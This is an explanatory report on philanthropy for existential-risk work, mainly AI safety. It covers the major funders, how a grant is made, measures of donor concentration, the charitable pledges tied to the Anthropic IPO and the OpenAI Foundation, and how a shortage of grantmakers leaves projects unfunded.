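# Donor concentration and grantmaker capacity in philanthropy for existential-risk work

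## Who pays for existential-risk work and how a grant is made

An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Unlike an ordinary disaster, such an event would leave nobody a chance to try again.

Donors who worry about existential risk support work on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has programmes on all three. Technical AI safety is research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and on noticing when they don't. People in AI policy develop and advocate rules for companies and governments. Biosecurity aims to prevent engineered pandemics or catch them early, while nuclear-risk work deals with arms control, accidents and escalation. Donors also pay for training programmes that bring new people into these fields.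 Most of the money now goes to AI safety, and most of the public evidence about how this philanthropy works comes from that field.

Philanthropy pays for much of the work on existential risk because much of it has no customer. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on trends in AI. Governments and newspapers use the data, but there is little commercial reason to produce it. Coefficient is the largest funder of AI safety work and wrote the piece to recruit other donors, so it had an interest in making this argument. Cari Tuna, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, told Forbes India in *Change agents* that competition pushes companies to make AI more capable as fast as they can, while managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries, which no single company can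 sell.

Companies pay for a good deal of safety research on their own models. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's view that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs huge computing power and the most advanced models, while outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans. Companies also give help in kind. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, describes a programme that sponsors outside developers' access to OpenAI's life-sciences model so that they can build tools against pandemics.

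Governments fund research and run public bodies that test AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, whose first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund totals over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the United States, a draft bill of June 2026 would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported strong opposition from House Democrats and doubts among the Republican leadership.

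### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, employs the staff who look for and investigate potential grants. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures sometimes declines grants that Coefficient's staff think outstanding, and Coefficient names some conservative groups working on AI policy as a likely poor fit. Forbes India reports that global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving. They also hold a stake in Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and in early 2025 they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

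Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its grant rounds, a changing panel of outsiders recommends where his money should go.

Several smaller funders work alongside these two. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and its fund managers judge applications as they come in. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both run funds and advise wealthy donors on AI safety, independently of Coefficient. The head of AI strategy at the newer Astralis Foundation, Julian Hazell, came from Coefficient, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The guide also has ties to Coefficient, which is the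 primary funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author.

The OpenAI Foundation is the newcomer with the most money behind it. It is a nonprofit separate from the company OpenAI but owns 26 percent of it, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Only part of the foundation's work concerns existential risk. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba writes that the programme he leads there will cover engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Other programmes cover disease research and jobs. Zaremba too writes that company spending on model safety is not enough without independent institutions to evaluate the models.

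### How a grant begins

Grantmakers are the people at these organisations who find, investigate and recommend grants, usually with someone else's money. They can judge proposals that applicants send in (passive grantmaking) or identify a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit people to run it (active grantmaking).

Hazell's time at Coefficient provides a small example of active grantmaking. He had noticed that AI safety fellowships tended to do well, and he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which then did only research, start one for practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a larger example, a public call for founders to take on problems in AI safety "that no one owns".

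A request for proposals falls between active and passive grantmaking. The funder chooses a problem and publicly invites applications, and the applicants propose the projects. One request can bring in 500 applications. Even a purely passive grantmaker can go beyond approving or rejecting an application by asking for a different budget, suggesting a hire or pushing the applicant to be more ambitious.

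### From first conversation to renewal

Coefficient has published more about how it makes grants than most funders have, so it is the best example. In a hypothetical case, three engineers in the United States have set up a nonprofit and want $600,000 over two years to build tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

A grantmaker at Coefficient, called the grant investigator in this role, hears about the engineers and arranges a call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes a short note to find out whether senior colleagues are interested. This is meant to spare the engineers weeks of work for a grant that was never likely. Toner's 2016 account, *Our Grantmaking So Far*, lists what an investigator tries to learn at this stage: why this grant is special, what the group could do with different amounts of money, who else might pay, and what could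 go wrong. Some Coefficient teams skip this step, and applicants who answered an open call may skip it too.

The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time, though complex or multi-year grants more often take four to six months. The investigator has to judge both the plan and the people. Because applicants have an incentive to present themselves favorably, grantmakers also talk to people who have worked closely with them and to neutral experts who can assess their output. This evidence can be hard to weigh. For instance, 80,000 Hours gives a composite case of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but who has since had anger-management training and seems to get on with a new team. There is no formula for how much this history should count against the applicant. In AI safety, grantmakers mostly rely on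 rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They occasionally make a rough calculation for a narrow question, such as how many people will attend a conference.

If the investigator still likes the project, they write up the case for it and send it to their manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. In a 2017 update, Toner described a "50/40/10 rule" for how well senior staff had to understand a programme officer's grants. For at least half of the officer's grantmaking, they had to understand the case and agree with it. For up to 40 percent more, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 percent needed only some basic checks. The organisation wanted decisions to rest on the judgment of someone who knew the field, so that it could back projects without easily checked evidence.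 This also means that a great deal depends on one person's judgment.

At some other funders, the donor personally approves each grant. Donors usually know less about the field than a grantmaker's colleagues do, and they give more weight to whether a project excites them, so 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers to make an especially clear case to donors.

A funder may agree to pay for only part of the work, or promise more money if the organisation reaches certain milestones. A restricted grant pays for a particular project, whereas general support lets the organisation spend the money as it sees fit. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, an organisation with a restricted grant must return any unspent money when the grant ends or ask for an extension.

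The organisation that investigates a grant generally doesn't pay for it. Coefficient Giving sends a recommendation to Good Ventures, to an affiliated body or to a charity that holds a donor-advised fund. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity into which a donor gives money now, taking the tax deduction, and from which grants go out later. The charity legally has the final say, but it almost never refuses. Coefficient Giving reports that more than 99.5 percent of the grants its leadership had conditionally approved went on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

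The choice of account can still matter to the recipient, because US tax law tests whether a charity gets enough of its income from the public. A charity that fails the test can be classed as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that grants from its donor-advised funds count towards passing, but grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not.

In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for a US nonprofit, 40 for a foreign one and 76 for a foreign university. Our three engineers want two years of funding, which puts their request among the slower ones to investigate, so they could expect their money about five to seven months after the investigation began, if all went smoothly. Coefficient can support individuals without an organisation, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires them to have a fiscal sponsor, an existing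 charity that agrees to receive the money on their behalf.

After that, the investigator checks in about every six months, usually by phone or with a short form. Formal reports matter little. Where the law requires them, Coefficient Giving's staff often never see them, and the organization tells grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. Renewal decisions draw on the informal conversations instead. For a renewal, an investigator assesses the group afresh, paying more attention to what it has achieved since the last grant.

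Grantees aren't guaranteed a second grant. When Coefficient Giving's animal-welfare programme decides to stop funding a group, it often gives the group one more year at the same annual level, according to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. Coefficient doesn't promise this or say whether its AI teams do the same. Past grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund must apply again, probably to different people, and wait six to eight months for the round to finish.

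### The funding bar and room for more funding

A funder may reject a good project because the same money could do more good elsewhere. Its funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. Expected value takes into account both how much good a success would do and how likely it is, so a project that will probably fail can still clear the bar if success would do enough good. In global health, Coefficient's bar is that a dollar should help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It has no such number for AI safety, where the bar is mainly the unwritten judgment of the people who apply it.

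Room for more funding is the extra money an organisation could use productively in a given period. To illustrate both ideas with invented figures, suppose a training programme asks for $1 million and a grantmaker expects the following:

| Part of the budget | New researchers | Cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First $400,000 | 8 | $50,000 |
| Next $300,000 | 3 | $100,000 |
| Last $300,000 | 1 | $300,000 |

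The returns fall because the programme runs short of good mentors. If the funder's bar is one researcher per $120,000, the programme has room for $700,000. The last $300,000 falls far short of that bar, even though the full million seems to clear it comfortably, buying 12 researchers at an average of about $83,000 each. The amount of room also depends on factors outside the programme. If another donor has already given $400,000, only $300,000 of room is left. If the funder comes into so much money that it lowers its bar to one researcher per $300,000, it will fund the whole request.

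Real grantmakers don't have such a table. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* quotes Oliver Habryka, who launched a platform for coordinating donors in 2026. Habryka says it is often very hard to tell how much room an organisation has for more funding, and that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively. It helps to ask what a group would do with a smaller or larger grant. Toner also described offering only part of the sum to see whether other funders supplied the rest, which tested whether the project had needed Open Philanthropy's money.

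## How concentrated the money is and how to measure it

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to an 80,000 Hours guide. Coefficient shared the 2025 figure privately and had not published it by August 2026.

Total giving is harder to measure. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety by mid-2026, and it cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over 50 percent of the funding through 2024. That estimate leaves out private grants, which 80,000 Hours thinks are a small part of the total.

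Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies a rough total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Dividing Coefficient's $400 million by this range doesn't give a reliable share, because the $400 million is from a year later and the field was growing fast. "Well over 50 percent" is about the most precise estimate of Coefficient's share that the public evidence supports, and that evidence ends in 2024.

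Funding data is worse for other existential risks than for AI safety. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropy for biosecurity at around $1 billion a year, but only a small fraction of that goes to preventing pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe, and its guide doesn't break the total down by funder. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Coefficient gives a figure for nuclear risk funding in these accounts. The measures below would work for any of these fields, but only AI safety has the data to calculate them.

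### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of the money. It doesn't reflect how the rest is divided, so if the largest funder gives 60 percent, the score is the same whether one donor or forty give the other 40 percent.

The Herfindahl index takes every funder into account by adding up the squares of their shares, with each share written as a fraction of total funding. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A field with a single funder has an index of 1, and a field with ten equal funders has an index of 0.1. The index is also the probability that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder.

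Dividing one by the index gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. This number is easier to picture than the index itself.

Take an invented field with seven funders, who hold 60, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 percent of the money:

0.60² + 2 × 0.10² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.36 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.39

The field has seven funders, but its concentration index of 0.39 makes it about as concentrated as a field with two or three equal funders (1/0.39 is about 2.6). Almost all of the index comes from the largest funder, so recruiting another small donor would barely change it.

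We can also put an upper limit on the effective number of funders in AI safety without knowing every donor's share. If one funder supplies more than half the money, the square of its share is more than 0.25, so the effective number must be below four no matter how many small donors there are. With a largest share of 60 percent the limit is 2.8, and with 70 percent it is about 2. If the estimate that 80,000 Hours cites is right, AI safety had fewer than four effective funders through 2024, counting all the money Coefficient directs as coming from one funder.

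A field's funding can look less concentrated than that of its individual organisations. If two funders each supply half of a field's money but never support the same organisation, the field has two effective funders but each organisation has only one.

### Givers, advisers and fortunes

The calculation so far has treated each funder as a separate decision-maker. Suppose instead that four of the seven invented funders, those giving 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent of the money, follow the largest one's advice. One group of people then decides where 90 percent of the money goes, and the other two funders decide on 5 percent each. The index rises to 0.815 and the effective number of funders falls to 1.2, although every funder gives as much as before.

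Donors rarely follow advice that closely. If the same four donors follow it for only half of their money, the adviser controls 75 percent, the index is 0.57 and the effective number is 1.7. Measured concentration therefore depends heavily on how often donors follow the adviser's recommendations.

Coefficient says that its partnerships team advises over 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. These donors can turn down a recommendation, as Good Ventures sometimes does, but the more often they accept, the less they add to the number of independent decisions. The concentration of decisions therefore lies somewhere between what you would get by counting each donor as fully independent and by counting them all as part of Coefficient. Nobody outside can calculate it more precisely, because Coefficient's article doesn't include the total these donors contribute or the fraction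 of its recommendations they accept.

Staff moves between funders make concentration even harder to measure. Klein (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* that the OpenAI Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to direct its health and life-sciences grants. Trefethen now works for a different funder but may well judge grants in much the same way as former colleagues do. An index based on each funder's share of the money doesn't measure any such similarity in judgment.

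Donors who never speak to each other can also depend on the same source of wealth. Jaan Tallinn and the couple behind Good Ventures, for example, both invested in Anthropic, so they could have less to give at the same time if its shares collapsed. This concentration can go unnoticed while prices are rising. Sam Bankman-Fried was a major backer of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available), and his grantees found out about the concentration when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed.

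It therefore makes sense to calculate concentration separately for donors, advisers and the sources of donors' wealth. The distinction will soon matter a great deal, because most of the new money that AI safety organisations hope for would come from many people who own shares in very few companies.

### What Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have promised

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at that price, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The company has also set aside shares for a Public Benefit Fund and for matching its employees' donations. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates for both set-asides. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)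 quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing.

| Source | Estimated value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | 80 percent of their equity at $83 a share |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | 5 percent of the company at about $95 a share |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $23 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $53 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
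| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Tax filing for the end of 2025 |

The fund, the employees' pledges and the match add up to TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion. The co-founders' $112 billion would be in addition to that, unless some of their gifts are also counted among the employees' pledges. The table totals $435 billion, but that sum mixes different dates and share prices, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

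Very little of this is a binding promise to fund anything in particular. The co-founders' pledges are voluntary and can be withdrawn, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business report. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and it's up to them to follow through. Anthropic's own commitment looks firmer. It agreed to give three shares for every share donated by longer-serving employees and one for every share donated by newer employees. In its filing for the share sale, it said it had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30, but it only has to hand them over if the employees donate.

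Anthropic planned the Public Benefit Fund as a limited liability company that it would wholly own, rather than as a foundation. In October the plan still needed stockholders' approval, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. UA.News later reported that the fund had received its nearly 850 million shares. Anthropic's board may choose to add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half. The fund may give to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions, so groups that lobby for AI laws will still need other donors for that work. In October neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled who would choose the beneficiaries of the wealth they had promised to share, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive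 IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

The OpenAI Foundation owns its assets, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge, but almost all of them are tied to one company. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It started that year with only about $14 million on hand and gave away $41 million during the year.

Its giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants within a year. It had approved that much over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the New York Times story. That $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of $167 billion.

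The law doesn't yet require the OpenAI Foundation to give money away faster. US private foundations usually have to pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he expects it to become a private foundation eventually. He was speaking with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, in a discussion published as *What should we do about all this AI money?* in Asterisk, a magazine that receives funding from Coefficient. At the 2025 valuation, a 5 percent rule would require the foundation to pay out roughly $8 billion a year.

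### When Anthropic's shares become available

People who owned Anthropic shares before its IPO agreed to restrictions on when they could sell or give them away. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's report.

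The co-founders have to wait longer to sell most of their stock: 365 days, or until November 2027, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. So the largest single pledge from Anthropic will probably contribute little in the first year.

Even then, a donor can move shares into a donor-advised fund and leave the money there. Reich calls these funds "a scandal" because they have no minimum annual payout and the organisations that run them earn fees on the money that stays in them. Berger is less worried, since the average fund seems to pay out around 20 percent a year, much more than a typical foundation. Reich accepts that the average is around 15 to 20 percent but points out that the industry doesn't publish figures for each fund. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years and others leave the money for a lifetime, so we can't tell from the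 average which group Anthropic's employees will resemble.

### How much they might give each year

The best-known forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) covers the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. According to TNW, the forecast assumes about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and a 10 percent annual payout, which gives $37 billion a year. 80,000 Hours quotes Ransohoff's range as $37 billion to $100 billion. At the same payout rate, the top of that range would require $1 trillion in assets.

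Berger thinks the lower figure is reasonable as an order of magnitude. He puts the assets at perhaps $400 billion and says that a 10 percent payout "is not a crazy assumption". But he warns that the result depends on the valuations of two volatile companies, and that outcomes could vary much more than a single figure suggests. Berger isn't a neutral judge of the estimate. TNW calls Coefficient the largest expected beneficiary of the new giving, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives.

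Reich thinks the forecast could be far too high or far too low. In earlier waves of new wealth, rich people typically gave away about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, despite public campaigns for them to give more. At those rates, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce only $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. The comparison is a bit unfair to Ransohoff, because much of the $370 billion already belongs to a charity or has been pledged, while Reich's rates describe what wealthy people give in general. But giving could exceed the forecast if people who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years spend quickly because they expect philanthropy to have fewer problems to solve afterwards.

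Nobody knows how much of this money would go to existential-risk work. Only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes deals with such risks directly. KSL reported that at least one Anthropic co-founder planned to donate to a children's savings programme. But TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research were likely recipients.

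A small share of total giving would be enough to change the field. If total giving reached $37 billion a year, donors would have to direct less than 3 percent of it to AI safety to match the $1 billion that Coefficient plans to spend in 2026. If it were only $3.7 billion, they would have to direct 27 percent. A 3 percent share seems quite likely given how many people at both companies care about AI safety, but 27 percent would require donors to make it one of their main causes.

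### Whether the new money would reduce concentration

Berger expects new donors to defer to existing organisations such as Coefficient on "well under 50 percent" of the money. Roughly half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he says won't defer to Coefficient at all. So even if every Anthropic donor followed Coefficient's advice, that would cover only about half the money.

That guess covers all causes, though, and deference could be higher in AI safety. An Anthropic employee who wants to support a hospital has many advisers to choose from, while Coefficient has far more experience of AI safety grants than almost anyone else. Reich says that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, want to spend their money while alive and don't want to employ a huge staff, but can usually have only two of these. His solution is to give through an organisation like Coefficient.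 That would also leave more decisions to the same few people.

A hypothetical example shows how much measured concentration depends on what is counted. Suppose that in a few years Good Ventures and the OpenAI Foundation each supply 25 percent of the money for AI safety. Fifty Anthropic donors give 0.8 percent each, and two unrelated funders give 5 percent each. Coefficient advises Good Ventures, and half of the Anthropic donors also follow its advice. For simplicity, assume that all of Good Ventures' money comes from Facebook.

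| How the money is grouped | Shares, in percent | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By giver | 25, 25, 5, 5 and fifty of 0.8 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| By who decides | 45, 25, 5, 5 and twenty-five of 0.8 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| By company behind the fortune | 40, 25, 25, 5, 5 | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| With all AI company shares as one source | 65, 25, 5, 5 | 0.49 | 2.0 |

In the earlier example with seven funders, the effective number was 2.6 counted by giver, and 1.2 counted by who decided when four donors followed the largest one's advice. Both figures are much higher here. But if those seven funders had unrelated fortunes, the effective number of fortunes was 2.6 in that example, and here it is 2.0 if Anthropic and OpenAI count as one source or 3.4 if they count as two.

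They could reasonably be counted as one, because a general loss of confidence in AI would probably hurt both companies. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10 percent before the market opened on November 20, the day after they began trading, and Nvidia and several other AI-related stocks fell as well. But the two companies are rivals, and one could gain customers if the other was failing. OpenAI also has problems of its own. It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), although it expects its revenue to triple in 2027. The true figure is probably between those in the last two rows of the table.

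Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day, dropped below it within a week, and then recovered. Every $10 change in the share price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund alone by about $8.5 billion.

On these numbers, the new money would probably spread funding decisions among more people but tie much more of the funding to AI company shares. That might still leave AI safety organisations better off, because the sums are so large. If the $435 billion in promised and existing assets lost three quarters of its value, donors would still have over $100 billion, many times what philanthropists have ever spent on the field. The greater danger is that organisations expand to fit the budgets of a boom year and then have to shrink. AI safety might also need less money if shares crashed because AI progress stalled. For groups that work on nuclear weapons or natural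 pandemics, a fall in AI shares would cut their donors' budgets without reducing those risks.

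## How a shortage of evaluators leaves good projects unfunded

New donors could bring AI safety billions of dollars a year, but a project gets none of it until somebody has investigated it and decided to fund it. The field's evaluation capacity is the number of hours that competent grantmakers can spend investigating grants in a given period. When that capacity is small relative to the money available, projects that donors would gladly support go unfunded even as unspent money accumulates.

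### Two limits on what a funder can spend

A funder can't spend more than its budget, and it can't spend more than its staff have time to investigate and approve. Yearly spending is therefore the smaller of the budget and this product:

grantmakers × investigation hours each ÷ hours per investigation × approval rate × average grant

A hypothetical field has a budget of $1 billion and 50 grantmakers. Each grantmaker works 1,800 hours a year and spends two thirds of that time, or 1,200 hours, on investigations. (Hazell guesses that other duties, such as hiring colleagues and advising grantees, took up about a third of his time at Coefficient.) Each investigation takes 60 hours, 40 percent of investigations end in a grant, and the average grant is $1 million.

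- 50 grantmakers × 1,200 hours = 60,000 hours
- 60,000 hours ÷ 60 = 1,000 investigations
- 1,000 × 40 percent = 400 grants
- 400 × $1 million = $400 million

The other $600 million stays unspent. If a new donor adds $200 million, the field still spends $400 million and has $800 million left over. But one more grantmaker completes 20 investigations and makes eight grants, which raises spending by $8 million.

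The field would need 125 such grantmakers to spend its whole budget. Fifty would be enough if the average grant rose to $2.5 million, or if the average investigation took only 24 hours. That average includes investigations that end in rejection, which in the example are 600 of the 1,000 and take 60 percent of the hours. If grantmakers could identify the weak proposals after 10 hours each, the same 50 people could investigate 2,000 proposals and make 800 grants. One grantmaker described working roughly this way to 80,000 Hours. He looks for whichever information might make him say no the fastest, so that he can concentrate on the strongest proposals.

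Average grant size matters just as much, and actual grants vary greatly in size. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Giving away the same amount in $200,000 grants would take 183 grants.

The formula assumes there are always more good proposals to investigate. Suppose the invented field produces only 250 fundable proposals a year. Spending then stops at $250 million, and 22,500 of the 60,000 hours go unused, even if grantmakers investigate and reject one and a half proposals for every one they fund. Extra grantmakers would help only if they could generate new proposals. Most of the disagreement about whether AI safety needs more grantmakers is about whether it is limited by money, hours or proposals.

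### Why the better project can wait longer

A funder that is short of hours has to care about what each hour produces. The useful quantity is surplus, meaning the good a grant does beyond what the same money would do in a project that only just meets the funding bar:

surplus per hour = grant × (value relative to the bar − 1) ÷ hours needed

Here is how that works for two invented cases.

| | Renewal of a known group | New project |
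|---|---|---|
| Grant | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Value per dollar, relative to the bar | 1.5 | 3 |
| Surplus | $2.5 million | $400,000 |
| Hours to investigate | 20 | 60 |
| Surplus per hour | $125,000 | about $6,700 |

A dollar does twice as much good in the new project as in the renewal. But an hour of the grantmaker's time does almost 19 times as much good when spent on the renewal, so a sensible grantmaker does the renewal first. The new project would come first only if it were worth more than 38 times the bar or needed only about three hours of work. If larger cases keep arriving, the grantmaker may never get to it.

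More realistic assumptions make things worse for the small project. If 90 percent of renewals deserve the money, compared with 40 percent of new projects, the expected surplus per hour of evaluation is $112,500 for the renewal and about $2,700 for the new project. The calculation also assumes that any money not spent on these two projects goes to another that just meets the funding bar. When evaluators' hours are the scarce resource, that money sits in an account instead. If idle money is worth only half as much as money spent at the bar, an hour spent on the renewal is worth 30 times as much as an hour spent on the new project.

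This matters partly because small grants can be important. Habryka, whose platform for donors takes a fee on what they give, says in Mowshowitz's post on Lightcone Commons that many of the most effective grants are small. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a researcher who wanted to work on AI consciousness and received five weeks' pay to do that instead of applying for jobs. About a year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's models at the company's request. In principle, a grantmaker should count such later results when estimating a grant's value, but nobody could have known these in advance, and a success picked out in hindsight is a poor guide to how often similar grants succeed.

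Large new organisations are more likely to get a grantmaker's time than small ones. A grantmaker might need 300 hours to identify a gap, find a founder and plan a $20 million organisation worth twice the bar. That is five times the work of the small project, but it would yield about $67,000 an hour, ten times as much. A funder that ranks its work by yield per hour will renew its large grantees, build a few big new ones and let small applications pile up.

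### What grantmakers report

In 2026, Coefficient's AI teams closed a request for proposals on AI governance to free up staff time for creating new organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, described the decision in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). The teams also fund proposals that reach them and renew and expand past grants. Creating organisations through active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than this other work, but the teams had shifted towards it because many important gaps hadn't attracted good applications. Muehlhauser says they would have preferred to have enough staff to keep the request for proposals open as well.

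The closure is stronger evidence of a shortage of evaluators than a statement that staff are busy, because Coefficient gave up a source of proposals. It also suggests that a lack of excellent large projects was part of the problem, since Coefficient would probably have kept the open call if it had been bringing in plenty of them.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient opened in September, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Grants that large justify many hours of investigation. In April, by contrast, Coefficient's biosecurity team invited proposals from anyone and kept the initial reading short by asking for no more than 500 words, according to a notice in *Open Thread 428*. That team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. The closed call therefore reflects the situation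 of particular teams at Coefficient, and other teams may have more spare capacity or quicker ways to screen.

The most direct testimony about lost projects comes from Hazell, who had just left Coefficient when he wrote about the job in March 2026. He says he regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the bar for funding get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also says promising ideas for new projects went unexplored. He estimated, with low confidence and after 20 minutes' work, that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles.

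Hazell was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, and he doesn't say how many proposals were lost. His claim also depends heavily on the word "plausibly", because nobody finished evaluating these proposals or knows how many of them deserved the money. 80,000 Hours warns of adverse selection, since other funders may have had good reasons to pass over a proposal.

Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually "will just sit in an account for another year".

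These figures probably overstate what one more person adds. Hazell expected his 30 to 60 grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, and $1 billion would be about $17 million to $33 million each. New staff at Coefficient may well handle more than the average because its grants are large, while 80,000 Hours says that a junior grantmaker elsewhere probably wouldn't move $30 million. But colleagues would have handled some of a newcomer's grants anyway, and if a team already takes its most valuable cases first, an extra person can only work on less valuable ones.

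The money seems to be growing faster than the staff. Coefficient's total giving rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, and Good Ventures wants to speed up further, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Hazell estimated from old staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff for global catastrophic risks grew 2 to 2.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26 to 36 percent a year. The two growth rates aren't strictly comparable because the giving figure includes global health and other causes.

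A delay in funding can end a project even if the money is still available a year later. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab with other job offers and used seed funding from Coefficient to start an organisation instead. Brewer thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower or had had fewer grantmakers. She doesn't name the organisation, so outsiders can't check this, but her account is plausible because people with good alternatives are the founders funders want and the least likely to wait.

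Evidence from other funders is thinner. 80,000 Hours says that several of them are worried about finding enough people to handle the coming money. Mowshowitz (2025), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* working well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still being unable to investigate every exciting application seriously. In 2021, the difficulty was finding worthy applications at all. By 2025, many good applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support. The fund was therefore short of money as well as evaluators' time, and more evaluators would have solved only part of its problem.

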